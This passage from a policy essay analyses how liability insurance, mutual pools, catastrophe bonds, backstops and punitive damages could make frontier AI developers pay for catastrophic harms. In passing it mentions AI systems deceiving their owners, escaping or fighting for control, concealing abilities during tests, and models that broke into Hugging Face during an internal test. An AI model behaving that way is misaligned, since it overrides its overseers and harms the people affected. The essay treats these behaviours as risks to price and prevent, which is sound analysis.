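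C is the policy limit, and the other letters mean the same as before. The developer in the running example has an A of $50 billion and takes its $0.4 billion precaution only if A + r × C is at least $80 billion.

| Policy limit | Saving if r is 1 | Saving if r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |
| $0.5bn | $0.253bn | $0.251bn |
| $20bn | $0.35bn | $0.30bn |
| $30bn | $0.40bn | $0.325bn |
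| $60bn | $0.55bn | $0.40bn |
| $150bn | $1bn | $0.625bn |

The $30 billion threshold from the earlier example assumes that the premium falls by the full amount a precaution saves the insurer. If the premium falls by only half that amount, the threshold rises to $60 billion. A $20 billion policy would then not change the developer's decision in that example. It would change the decision on a cheaper precaution, but only if the precaution cost between $0.25 billion and $0.35 billion.

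A $20 billion insurance policy makes much more difference to a poor developer than to a rich one. The next table shows how much of the harm from an accident a developer could pay for alone, and how much it and its insurer could pay for together.

| Solvency limit | $20bn accident | $200bn accident | $1tn accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 5%, then 100% | 0.5%, then 10.5% | 0.1%, then 2.1% |
| $50bn | 100% either way | 25%, then 35% | 5%, then 7% |
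| $300bn | 100% either way | 100% either way | 30%, then 32% |

With private insurance, a start-up that could pay for almost nothing itself could pay for a $20 billion accident in full. The same policy would add only about 7% to what a developer with $300 billion could pay. This is a problem for the proposal, because the richest developers also tend to have the most capable models and the most customers.

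But a developer with a high share price is not necessarily in the bottom row. Suppose investors value a company at $2 trillion, and an accident that does $200 billion of harm also destroys 97.5% of that value. The victims could collect only $50 billion, or $70 billion if the company had a $20 billion policy.

But the owners would lose the full $2 trillion, most of it through the collapse of the business and the rest to the victims. Cutting the chance of that by half a percentage point is worth $10 billion a year to them, so they would buy the $0.4 billion precaution without insurance, and the policy would add only $0.1 billion to their incentive. For a valuable but fragile company, a $20 billion policy therefore does more to compensate victims than to prevent accidents. The company in the running example has only $50 billion to lose. A rich developer resembles it only if its owners underestimate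 the danger or expect the business to survive a catastrophe largely intact.

### Nuclear power: a pool and a charge on every reactor

The United States faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed the shortage through a scheme that now has two layers. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026) describes them from a broker's perspective.

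Insurers supply the lower layer through a pool they formed, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which sells each site $500 million of liability cover. The reactor operators supply the upper layer, and pay only if claims from an accident exceed $500 million. Each operator then owes up to about $158 million for every reactor it runs, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the upper layer comes to about $15 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at the sum of the two layers and leaves any losses above that to Congress. No accident has yet reached the upper layer.

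The Act also channels liability, so victims' claims go to the operator's insurance whoever caused the accident. Without channelling, the reactor's designer, builder and fuel supplier would each want a policy against the same accident, and insurers would have to hold money against every policy. Channelling lets insurers put all the money they can spare behind one policy. Trout recommends it for AI for this reason.

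The nuclear insurance pool has been profitable for decades, but Trout reports that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has hardly grown since 1957. Rispoli still describes nuclear insurance as short of capacity. A good claims record therefore does not guarantee that insurers will offer much more cover, and AI developers should probably not expect private capacity to grow quickly by itself.

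The upper layer gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI liability, argues that this is partly why operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. According to Trout, when a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer once ignored warnings, the institute brought about their dismissal by passing the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator.

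The charge probably explains only a little of this. A $158 million bill is much smaller than the cost of losing a reactor's licence, and operators founded the institute in 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident showed that one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them. The charge also doesn't reward care directly, since well-run and badly run reactors owe the same amount.

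Copying the upper layer for AI would mean raising much more money per company, from far fewer companies. Suppose five developers each owed up to $30 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them. The developer responsible would already be bankrupt, so the other four would supply up to $120 billion. Its bankruptcy would remove a fifth of the scheme's funding, whereas the nuclear scheme is barely affected by losing one reactor operator. The accident could also frighten customers away from the other developers' agents, reducing their income just as they had to pay. Paying in instalments would help them, but victims would wait years for the money unless the government lent it.

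### An insurer that the developers own

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, which would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. They doubt that lawsuits can serve the same purpose, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

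In the earlier version of the plan, Trout uses the mutual as an incentive for developers, because it would return its surplus to its members. The threat is a joint underwriting association, a pool that the government would force insurance companies to join if the developers failed to organise themselves. Trout expects it to charge more and put less effort into prevention. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, which would ease the shortage of people able to question a developer's own researchers.

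A mutual adds less money for victims than its size suggests. If five developers each put in $5 billion, the fund holds $25 billion. But when one of them fails, its victims could have claimed that developer's $5 billion anyway, so the mutual adds only $20 billion. With two members, half the fund would be new money, and with one member none of it would be, which is the objection to captive insurers.

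A $20 billion layer from a mutual also affects the developer's premium no more than the same layer from anyone else. The case for a mutual therefore rests on inspection and research. Developers would have to show their security arrangements and failures to direct competitors, and may refuse to disclose enough, though independent staff under strict confidentiality could do most of the reviewing. Insurers can also pay for joint research without a mutual. Weil points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund and which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

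### Making competitors pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would bill the surviving developers directly instead of using the fund. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. This could raise more than any other private arrangement, because it is limited only by what the surviving developers can pay, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars.

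In the running example, the other developers would owe $150 billion after an accident. The precaution would together save them an expected $0.75 billion a year, but would save the developer that has to take it only $0.25 billion. Since the precaution costs $0.4 billion, the others would have to contribute at least $0.15 billion to get it done, and all of them would gain by paying. Friedman expects developers to make such agreements, covering shared safety tools, common practices and outside audits, and suggests that Congress exempt them from antitrust law.

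Bargaining among rivals may still fail. A company with a 10% share of the liability would gain $75 million a year from the precaution whether or not it helped pay for it. Each company would also have to know that the precaution was missing. An insurer can demand access before it sells a policy, but a competitor has no similar opportunity.

Like other crude prices, Friedman's formula does not reflect how careful a developer is, because its inputs measure only the developer's size. A careful company would pay for a careless rival's accident and might go bankrupt as a result.

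Friedman generally prefers that the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has spent all its own money, for the same reason that insurance should start at the solvency limit. But Friedman would consider an exception for a developer whose failure would be dangerous, for example because it was close to a breakthrough in safety research or because a less scrupulous company might buy its remaining assets. This exception seems unwise because every large developer could claim to qualify, and because a Chapter 11 reorganisation can keep a research team together while the shareholders lose everything.

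### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry have far more money than insurers do. A catastrophe bond lets them sell protection by paying into a separate company, which holds the money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays them a coupon, which works like a premium. The investors get their money back when the bond ends, unless the specified disaster happens. The company cannot go bankrupt because it already holds the cash it might have to pay out.

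Reti and Weil estimate what AI developers could raise in this way. They assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top, as they might for any poorly understood risk. The annual coupon is then 10% to 14% of the bond. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, given a legal requirement and more experience.

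The bonds' coupon would include a surcharge tied to an index of each developer's safety practices, which could have a larger effect than the bonds' small size suggests. If investors want to be paid the expected loss plus five times that amount, each dollar of expected loss costs the developer six dollars. A precaution that removed a dollar of expected loss would then save the developer six dollars, an r of 6, compared with an r of 1 under even perfect insurance pricing in the earlier examples. In the running example, a $5 billion bond would save the careful developer $0.15 billion a year, enough to make the precaution worthwhile without the other $25 billion of cover.

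This result assumes that investors keep the same multiple and that the index reflects the precaution. The multiple is mostly a charge for uncertainty, so, like an insurer's loading, it might reward developers more for reassuring investors than for reducing risk. The same arithmetic would apply to an ordinary insurer whose loading rose and fell with the risk.

Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably also cause AI shares to crash, so investors would lose on the bonds and on the rest of their portfolios together. Hurricane bonds do not have this problem. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take that as a sign that the danger was greater than developers admitted, but it might equally mean that investors did not trust the bonds' definition of a catastrophe.

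### Putting the layers together

A government could combine these arrangements. The table shows one way to pay for the $200 billion accident, using an optimistic estimate for each private layer.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | When they put up the money |
|---|---|---|
| First $50bn | The developer | After the accident |
| Next $20bn | Insurers or a mutual | Before |
| Next $5bn | Bond investors | Before |
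| Next $120bn | Four other developers, $30bn each | After |
| Last $5bn | Nobody | Never |

Victims would recover almost everything, provided the other developers could pay. But the developer would pay a premium or coupon on only $25 billion of the cover. If r were 1, the precaution would save the developer $0.375 billion a year, still slightly less than it costs. So the arrangement compensates victims much better than it deters accidents, unless the other developers use their influence or the bond coupon responds as strongly as it could.

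*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a different three-part structure of compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. If the developers are rich, however, they can pay for such losses themselves, and sharing the losses would weaken the incentive to prevent them. A pool would then be more useful above the private insurance than below it.

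### A government that pays above a limit

Governments already promise to cover part of some insurers' losses. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, and in 2002 Congress created a programme to bring them back. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays terrorism losses equal to 20% of its premiums for the previous year in the lines of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise, though the Treasury can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

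On the same terms, the government would not cover enough of an AI loss. If insurers kept 20% of a $150 billion policy, they would owe $30 billion, but Trout thinks they could pay only $20 billion. To keep them within that limit, the government would have to cover at least 87% of the loss.

The main objection to a free backstop is that it leaves the insurer indifferent to most of the damage. It compensates victims at taxpayers' expense but gives the developer no more incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose the developer's insurer pays the first $20 billion above the solvency limit and the government pays the other $130 billion. Halving the chance of the accident cuts the insurer's expected payouts by $0.1 billion a year and the government's by $0.65 billion. If the government charges nothing, the developer gains none of that $0.65 billion and declines the precaution, just as it would with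 a $20 billion policy and no backstop.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes copying another part of the terrorism programme. The federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical attacks, and under the proposal it would also make them price the most severe AI risks. This would cost little and would show which scenarios insurers had never considered. It would not add to the money available, and estimates from companies with nothing at stake deserve some suspicion.

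### Charging developers for the government's promise

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments already insure catastrophes in effect, because they cannot credibly refuse to help the victims, and so might as well charge for it. Under Trout's plan, any company that trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run. In the running example, an accurate fee for the government's $130 billion layer would come to $1.3 billion a year, and taking the precaution would halve it.

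Earlier government schemes were not designed to price risk accurately. In the nuclear programme, the fee for federal indemnity (the government's promise to pay claims) was a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power output. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running the reactor more safely.

Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method most rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents put the annual chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted that only 25% would. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, about 0.47. The other 60% put the chance below 1 in 1,000,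 but respondents had predicted 75%, so that answer scores about −0.22. Someone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

Developers would still want to understate the danger, since they pay the fee. Trout proposes leaving a company's own answers out when calculating its fee, so a developer that understated the risk would lower only its rivals' fees. The proposal also includes penalties for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

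The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic funding. The government adds up the square roots of the private contributions to a project, squares the total, and tops the project up to that amount. A project with one $100 million donor gets no top-up. If four developers give $25 million each, the square roots (in millions of dollars) add up to 20, so the project receives $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. Research that several developers find useful therefore gets far more support than research only one of them values.

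Honest experts can still be wrong, and for the largest disasters small differences in probability produce enormous differences in the fee. For a catastrophe as costly as Covid-19 was to the United States, about $16 trillion, an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 implies a fee of $16 billion a year, and 1 in a million implies $16 million. Informed people disagree by at least that much. Also, if the survey covers only how dangerous a model of a given size is likely to be, a careful and a careless developer with equal computing power would pay the same, and the scheme would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fee.

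Trout acknowledges that for human extinction the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance, since nobody would be left to compensate. Weil's doubts about directly taxing AI risk apply here too. Weil explained on AXRP that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

### Damages for what might have happened

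Weil would instead rely on the punitive damages mentioned earlier, which make a developer that causes a small accident pay for the larger one it risked. Under Weil's formula, each victim receives:

U × (victim's harm ÷ total expected harm) × (E ÷ average E)

U is the expected cost of all the harm the developer risked but could not have paid for. The first fraction divides U among the ordinary injuries the model was likely to cause. E measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The award is therefore larger for an accident closely related to a catastrophe.

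Weil considers a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion, so U is $81 billion. If the model was likely to do $500 million of ordinary harm in total, a victim who lost $5 million would receive $810 million in punitive damages, assuming a typical E.

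American courts could not make this award today. They generally require malice or recklessness before they add punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. This award is 162 times the compensation. Trout also objects that courts would estimate U inconsistently and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the damages it expects to pay.

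The developer in the running example also could not pay $81 billion in near-miss damages, so these damages would be limited by the developer's ability to pay, which is the problem they were meant to avoid. Insurance could not always cover the shortfall, because some states, including New York and California, forbid insurers to cover punitive damages.

Even so, the idea works well with an insurance requirement in one respect, because it would give developers a reason of their own to look for more cover. On AXRP, Weil suggested that courts start by assuming a low limit on what insurers can cover, and count harm above it towards punitive damages. If a developer then showed that it held a $100 billion policy, harm below $100 billion would no longer count.

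Hanson, an economist, had proposed a simpler version in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson would hold developers strictly liable, require them to insure, and set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, stealing property and fighting the owners for control. If M is $10 million and F is 3, a $10 million accident with no warning signs would cost the developer $20 million. The same accident would cost $1.62 billion with four signs and about $131 billion with all eight. Hanson later added that most of the money beyond the victims' losses should go to the wider public.

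An insurer would find this formula easier to price than a jury's estimate of the risk of extinction. Weil considers it fairly arbitrary, since it weights every sign equally and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. The formula is also dated, because two of its eight signs, acting as an agent and working across a wide range of tasks, now describe ordinary commercial products. With F at 3, those two signs alone would multiply the damages for many routine accidents by nine.

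### Whether the same precautions prevent both

Near-miss damages, foom liability and the hope that a $20 billion policy might prevent a $16 trillion disaster all assume that what prevents smaller accidents also makes larger ones less likely. Hanson argues that a runaway AI needs so many things to go wrong at once that for each complete disaster there should be many partial ones, in which the system tries and fails to deceive its owners or escape. He concludes that a developer that worked hard to avoid the partial failures would avoid most of the complete ones. Trout more cautiously claims only that reducing catastrophes reduces extinction risk to the extent that the two are correlated.

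The claim is convincing for security and containment, as the Hugging Face breach suggested. But insurers reward a precaution only for reducing insured losses. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on one of two projects. Better monitoring would cut the annual chance of a $20 billion power failure from 1% to 0.5%. Research into whether models conceal their abilities during tests would cut the annual chance of a $16 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The public would gain an expected $100 million a year from the monitoring and $800 million from the research. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $20 billion would save an expected $100 million a year from the monitoring but only $1 million from the research. Its discounts and conditions would all favour monitoring, and if the developer had only one good team, insurance could draw that team away from the more valuable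 research.

The claim is weakest for dangers that give no warning. A model might behave well in every small matter and cause serious harm only once it was capable enough to succeed. Weil concedes in a blog post for LawAI, a research institute, that near-miss damages cannot reduce risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Insurance has the same limitation, because insurers learn from accidents and tests. Pressure to eliminate small failures could increase the danger if developers trained their models to stop failing visibly without fixing the cause.

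Nobody has measured how closely insurable and uninsurable risks are related. It seems reasonable to expect insurance to help somewhat with uninsurable risks, mostly by improving security, but unwise to rely on it for the worst of them.

### Refusing permission

A government can also forbid a company to train or release a model. Such a ban takes effect before any harm occurs and does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. It is the only one of these measures that could prevent a disaster that gave no warning and left no one to sue.

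The usual objection is that officials do not know enough. Weil prefers the insurance-based licence described earlier because an insurer's price reflects a comparison of costs and benefits that officials are poorly placed to make. Weil adds that developers and regulators may all sincerely believe a fatal model is safe, and that only a general ban on such systems would prevent that mistake. A ban would be very hard to enforce worldwide.

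These are good reasons to refuse permission rarely, but they are weaker for losses far larger than insurance would cover. If a policy pays at most $20 billion, its price contains almost no information about the risk of a $16 trillion disaster, so the regulator cannot leave that judgment to the insurer. The regulator also needs to know less than a court or a tax office would. A court setting an award or a tax office setting a fee has to choose between probabilities such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, while a regulator refusing permission has to decide only that the danger is above the level the public should accept.

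An insurance requirement can unintentionally become a ban. If the law required $150 billion of cover tomorrow, no developer could buy it, and frontier development would stop even though no official had found a particular model too dangerous. Trout calls halting AI for lack of available insurance a pyrrhic victory. A government that wants to stop a model should say so and give its reasons, so that the developer can challenge them in court.

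## Phasing the requirement in and raising it

A workable requirement has to start near the coverage insurers already sell and rise from there. Lawmakers also have to decide which companies must insure, for which activities, and what happens to companies that do not comply.

### Which companies have to insure

Lawmakers could identify frontier developers by their computing power, their finances or what their models can do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that would put frontier developers under federal oversight, uses computing power and finances. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It is "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent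 at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they control catastrophic risks adequately.

Those thresholds make sense for a law about reports and audits, because rich companies can most easily bear the cost, but they are a poor fit for an insurance requirement, because the companies with the least money are the least able to pay for an accident. A start-up that spent $3 billion on a model and earned $40 million from it would not count as large under them. The law should use computing power or capability to decide whether a developer must insure, and the developer's finances only to decide how much cover it needs.

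Regulators can check computing power fairly easily, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to review its computing threshold at least every two years and to consider such advances, but it allows the official only to raise the threshold. If a better method produced an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the threshold would have to fall to include it.

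A model's capability is a better guide to the harm it could do than computing power is, but a developer can test its models half-heartedly and find nothing alarming. A sensible compromise would require every developer above a computing threshold to insure unless independent tests showed that its models could not do serious harm. The regulator could also require insurance for a model below the threshold if tests showed that it could do such harm.

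### Which activities need cover

If insurance were required only once a developer released a model, harms from earlier testing and internal use could go uncovered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a policy that covered only customers' use would not have applied. The FRONTIER Act would extend its outside assessments to internal use, and its emergency powers to both development and internal use.

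An insurance law could apply to the same activities and require more cover as the danger grows. A developer would need a basic amount of cover before a large training run, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It would need more before giving the model's agents access to the internet, and still more before selling the model. One company-wide policy could cover all three stages.

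### Who sets the amount

Under Weil's licensing plan, a regulator matches the required cover to the largest harm a developer's systems could plausibly cause, and a developer that buys the cover has a right to a licence. In a February 2026 talk, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil also called for insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

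The regulator therefore judges how bad an accident could be, and the insurer judges how likely it is. Weil's claim that officials would not need expert knowledge of which models are safe seems too optimistic, because they would still have to know whether a model could disable a regional grid or only a single substation. But large mistakes about the possible harm would often not change the insurance required. If insurers will sell at most $20 billion of cover, a developer that could do $200 billion of harm needs the same policy as one that could do $2 trillion.

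The automatic licence is harder to defend when the possible harm far exceeds the cover, because the insurer has priced only a small part of that harm. The regulator should keep the power to refuse a licence in such cases.

### Measuring what a developer could pay

A regulator could estimate the solvency limit with a stress test like those the Federal Reserve runs on large banks. Suppose a developer's business is worth $2 trillion. The test might assume that the government suspends the developer's main model for a year, a third of its customers leave, and investors who have lost money on other AI companies are reluctant to help. The solvency limit would be $300 billion if the business kept 15% of its value under those conditions, or $50 billion if it kept 2.5%.

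Reasonable examiners could disagree by that much. The regulator should lean towards the lower figure, because an insurer that starts paying too early can try to recover the money from a developer that is still solvent. The regulator should repeat the test every year, and after a large dividend, new secured borrowing or the sale of a profitable division.

### The penalty for having no cover

A penalty for going uninsured works only if it costs more than the insurance. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed owners. Lawmakers could require a certificate of insurance with each statement, which would also help them track old models that developers sell to poorer companies.

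But the bill's specific penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. At the prices Trout expects, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, so a developer would save money by paying the fine instead. An insurance law would need a much larger penalty and a power to suspend the developer's models.

### An illustrative schedule

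The following schedule is illustrative, and no one has proposed it. It begins with a year of preparation, in which developers register, take the stress test, report incidents and give insurers access to their models. Every policy starts paying once losses reach the developer's solvency limit.

| Year | Private cover | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3bn | Existing insurers |
| 2 | $0.5bn | Existing insurers, near the most Trout expects them to sell |
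| 3 | $1bn | A mutual or compulsory pool, with some catastrophe bonds |
| 4 | $2bn | A mutual or compulsory pool, with some catastrophe bonds |
| 5 to 7 | $4bn, $8bn, $16bn | The same sources, with more capital and reinsurance |
| 8 onwards | $20bn | The most Trout thinks insurers could supply to one company |

The amount that a particular developer must buy is the smallest of three figures:

min(S, M, H − A)

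S is the amount in the table, M is the largest policy that insurers offer to developers in general, and H is the largest harm that this developer's models could plausibly cause. As before, A is the solvency limit. A developer that could pay for H itself would not need a policy. If tests showed that a developer's models had gained a dangerous new ability, such as breaking into power networks without help, the developer would immediately move to the following year's amount.

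Each year the regulator would collect binding offers from insurers for the next step. If insurers offered no developer enough cover, the requirement would stay the same for another year. Developers that owned a mutual might keep its offers small to avoid higher premiums, so the government would set up the compulsory pool that Trout describes if M did not rise for two years in a row.

From year 3, the other developers would share any loss above the private cover, each owing up to a tenth of its own solvency limit. Suppose there are five developers, all with models that could plausibly do $1 trillion of harm. Three can pay $300 billion each, one can pay $50 billion and one can pay $1 billion. The table shows who would pay in year 4 if either the poorest developer or one of the richest caused a $200 billion accident.

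| | Poorest developer | One of the richest |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency limit | $1bn | $300bn |
| Private cover | $2bn | $2bn |
| Developer pays | $1bn | $200bn |
| Insurer pays | $2bn | nothing |
| Other developers pay | $95bn | nothing |
| Victims go without | $102bn | nothing |

The rich developer would also pay a much lower premium than the poor one, because its insurer owes nothing until the harm passes $300 billion. If the poor developer has a 2% annual chance of an accident that uses up its policy, and the rich one has a 0.1% chance, the fair premiums are $40 million and $2 million.

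If premiums fully reflect how careful each developer is, the policy triples the poor developer's financial reason to be careful. Halving its 2% risk would save it $10 million a year in expected payments and another $20 million in premiums. Halving the rich developer's 0.1% risk would save it $150 million in expected payments but only $1 million in premiums. The private layer hardly affects the rich developer, whose main contribution is its promise to pay up to $30 billion for other companies' accidents.

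That promise subsidises the poor developer. If that developer has a 1% annual chance of the $200 billion accident, each rich developer expects to pay $300 million a year on its behalf. The article on the Oxford Law Blogs suggests that developers might protect themselves against this by forming mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The rich developers might also try to drive the poor one out of business.

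Charging the poor developer in advance for the other companies' $95 billion would cost it $950 million a year, almost everything it has. A compromise would limit each developer's claim on the shared layer to ten times its private cover, making the limit $20 billion in this example. The rich developers would then risk much less, but victims would go uncompensated for $177 billion of their losses.

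### Developers and models that are hard to insure

Insurers might reject a developer because its models are dangerous or its records are too poor to assess. They might also be avoiding AI altogether, as CSIS reports many are. The law should require insurers to give the regulator written reasons for rejecting a developer.

American states find insurers for drivers whom ordinary companies reject, but a permanent arrangement like this would let a frontier developer ignore a justified refusal. A compulsory pool could instead sell the developer 90 days of expensive cover for its existing models, with no new releases or large training runs. If the developer still had no insurer by then, the regulator would suspend its models. The developer could avoid suspension by raising new money from shareholders and placing the required amount in a trust for victims. The trust would compensate victims as well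 as a policy would, but the regulator would have to check the developer because no insurer would be doing it.

Publishing a model's weights creates a longer-lasting risk, because nobody can withdraw every copy. Suppose a published model has a 0.1% chance each year, for ten years, of causing a loss that uses up a $2 billion policy. The expected loss is $2 million a year, or $20 million over the decade. A developer that bought one year of cover and then closed would have paid for only a tenth of that. The insurer should therefore collect the full $20 million before publication.

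This rule would make it harder for universities and charities to publish powerful models. The regulator could exempt models that add little to what people can already do with free ones. The insurer would owe nothing if a court blamed only the criminal who had altered a published model.

Foreign developers may have no American office where victims can deliver a lawsuit. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on product liability for AI, would require each foreign developer to name an American agent to receive legal papers before offering a system in the United States. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer from deploying any AI system there without an agent. The agent would not have to pay damages, so an insurance law could also require a certificate from an insurer with enough assets in the United States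 to pay them, and put it in the same public register as the agent's name.

A parent company might try to avoid the requirement by training its models in a subsidiary with few assets. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates together, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Taken literally, that definition leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. An insurance law should cover both direct and indirect ownership. It should also measure the solvency limit of the company that victims could sue, unless the parent guarantees that company's debts.

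The AI LEAD Act might give customers a reason to check whether developers can pay. Under the bill, businesses that deploy an AI system can ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the grid accident, the electricity company could remain in the lawsuit because the developer was insolvent. A customer that understood this might insist on a well-insured developer.

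Some harm will appear years after a policy ends. Doctors who retire often make a single payment for "tail" cover, which insures them against later claims about past treatment. A developer that goes bankrupt cannot make such a payment, so its insurer should collect the money in advance. If the tail costs twice the $40 million annual premium, the insurer could collect $16 million a year for five years. The law should also specify which year's policy pays when a model released in 2027 does harm in 2031. The simplest rule is to use the policy in force when the harm occurs, or the last policy if the developer has closed.

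### Cost to small companies

Trout's estimated prices would be hard on start-ups. Suppose a start-up spends $1 billion on AI over three years, or $333 million a year. In year 1 of the schedule, its $300 million policy would cost 5% to 9% of its annual AI spending. If prices did not fall, the $2 billion policy in year 4 would cost $120 million to $200 million, or 36% to 60% of that annual spending.

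Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover if they do less. The schedule follows the same idea. A start-up with $1 billion whose models could do at most $1.5 billion of harm would never need more than $500 million of cover. But if its models could do $200 billion of harm, it could not pay for most of that itself, which is the problem the law is meant to address.

Part of the objection remains, because much of a start-up's premium would not pay for expected harm. If the expected loss is 2% of the policy limit and the premium is 8%, three-quarters of the premium covers uncertainty, capital and expenses. The government could lower premiums by reinsuring small developers' policies at cost, but it would have to estimate the risk itself.

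### High premiums as a ban

Weil's view that an unaffordable premium should slow a developer down assumes that the premium is high because the developer is dangerous. A premium can also be high because insurers are short of capital and information.

Comparing developers helps to separate these causes. If insurers charge four developers 8% of the policy limit and the fifth 30%, the fifth probably has a problem of its own. If they charge all five 30%, the market may be too small or all five may be dangerous, and premiums can't show which. The schedule would stop the requirement from rising, but public officials would still have to assess the models.

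### Insurers as unelected regulators

An insurer that can close a company by refusing to cover it has a power that normally belongs to governments. Weil replies that insurers have long done similar work. They developed boiler inspections, and they have required airworthy planes and qualified pilots for aviation cover. These precedents suggest that insurers can carry out inspections, but they are weaker evidence that insurers can judge the risks of frontier models, because engineers understood how boilers fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail.

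Trout raises a related worry, that successful private oversight could leave the government without expertise of its own, but replies that private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety standard and then lobbied to make it law, as they did with airbags. The government should still employ its own evaluators, since it needs them to judge risks far above the policy limit. It should also make insurers publish their general safety conditions and let developers appeal against them. Appeals would matter most if there were only one insurer.

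Insurers could also lobby for weaker liability, because they pay less when their policyholders owe less. Trout cites a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of influence by the insurance lobby. But frontier developers are much richer than most policyholders, and they would also want weaker liability.

### Pressure to lower the amount

Inflation can make a required amount too small even if nobody votes to reduce it. Since 1985, American law has required most hired lorries carrying ordinary freight between states to have at least $750,000 of liability cover. Forty years later the figure was the same, although prices had roughly tripled. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the charge on reactor operators for inflation every five years.

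An AI insurance law should follow the nuclear example and make increases automatic. To delay or reduce one, the regulator would have to publish evidence that insurers could not supply the cover. Developers might still persuade Congress to change the law, but they would have to do so in public.

### Legislation in December 2026

None of the main American proposals on AI safety or liability appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing a framework for such a requirement. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026, and it was still with House committees according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

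Weil writes that linking the bill's auditors to insurance would take only an amendment, but that amendment would have to make substantial changes. The bill makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, whereas an insurer is useful because it has to pay for the harm. The bill also requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and an insurer earning most of its income from developers might not qualify. Congress would have to decide whether insurers should replace the auditors or hire them.

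The bill would also override state laws that give developers new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A developer might argue that safety inspections required by a state insurance law are such a duty.

California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have weakened the case for insurance by protecting certified developers from lawsuits. Weil expects more bills like it. Connecticut has passed a milder version, a pilot that lets the state approve up to five private certifiers. Their approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

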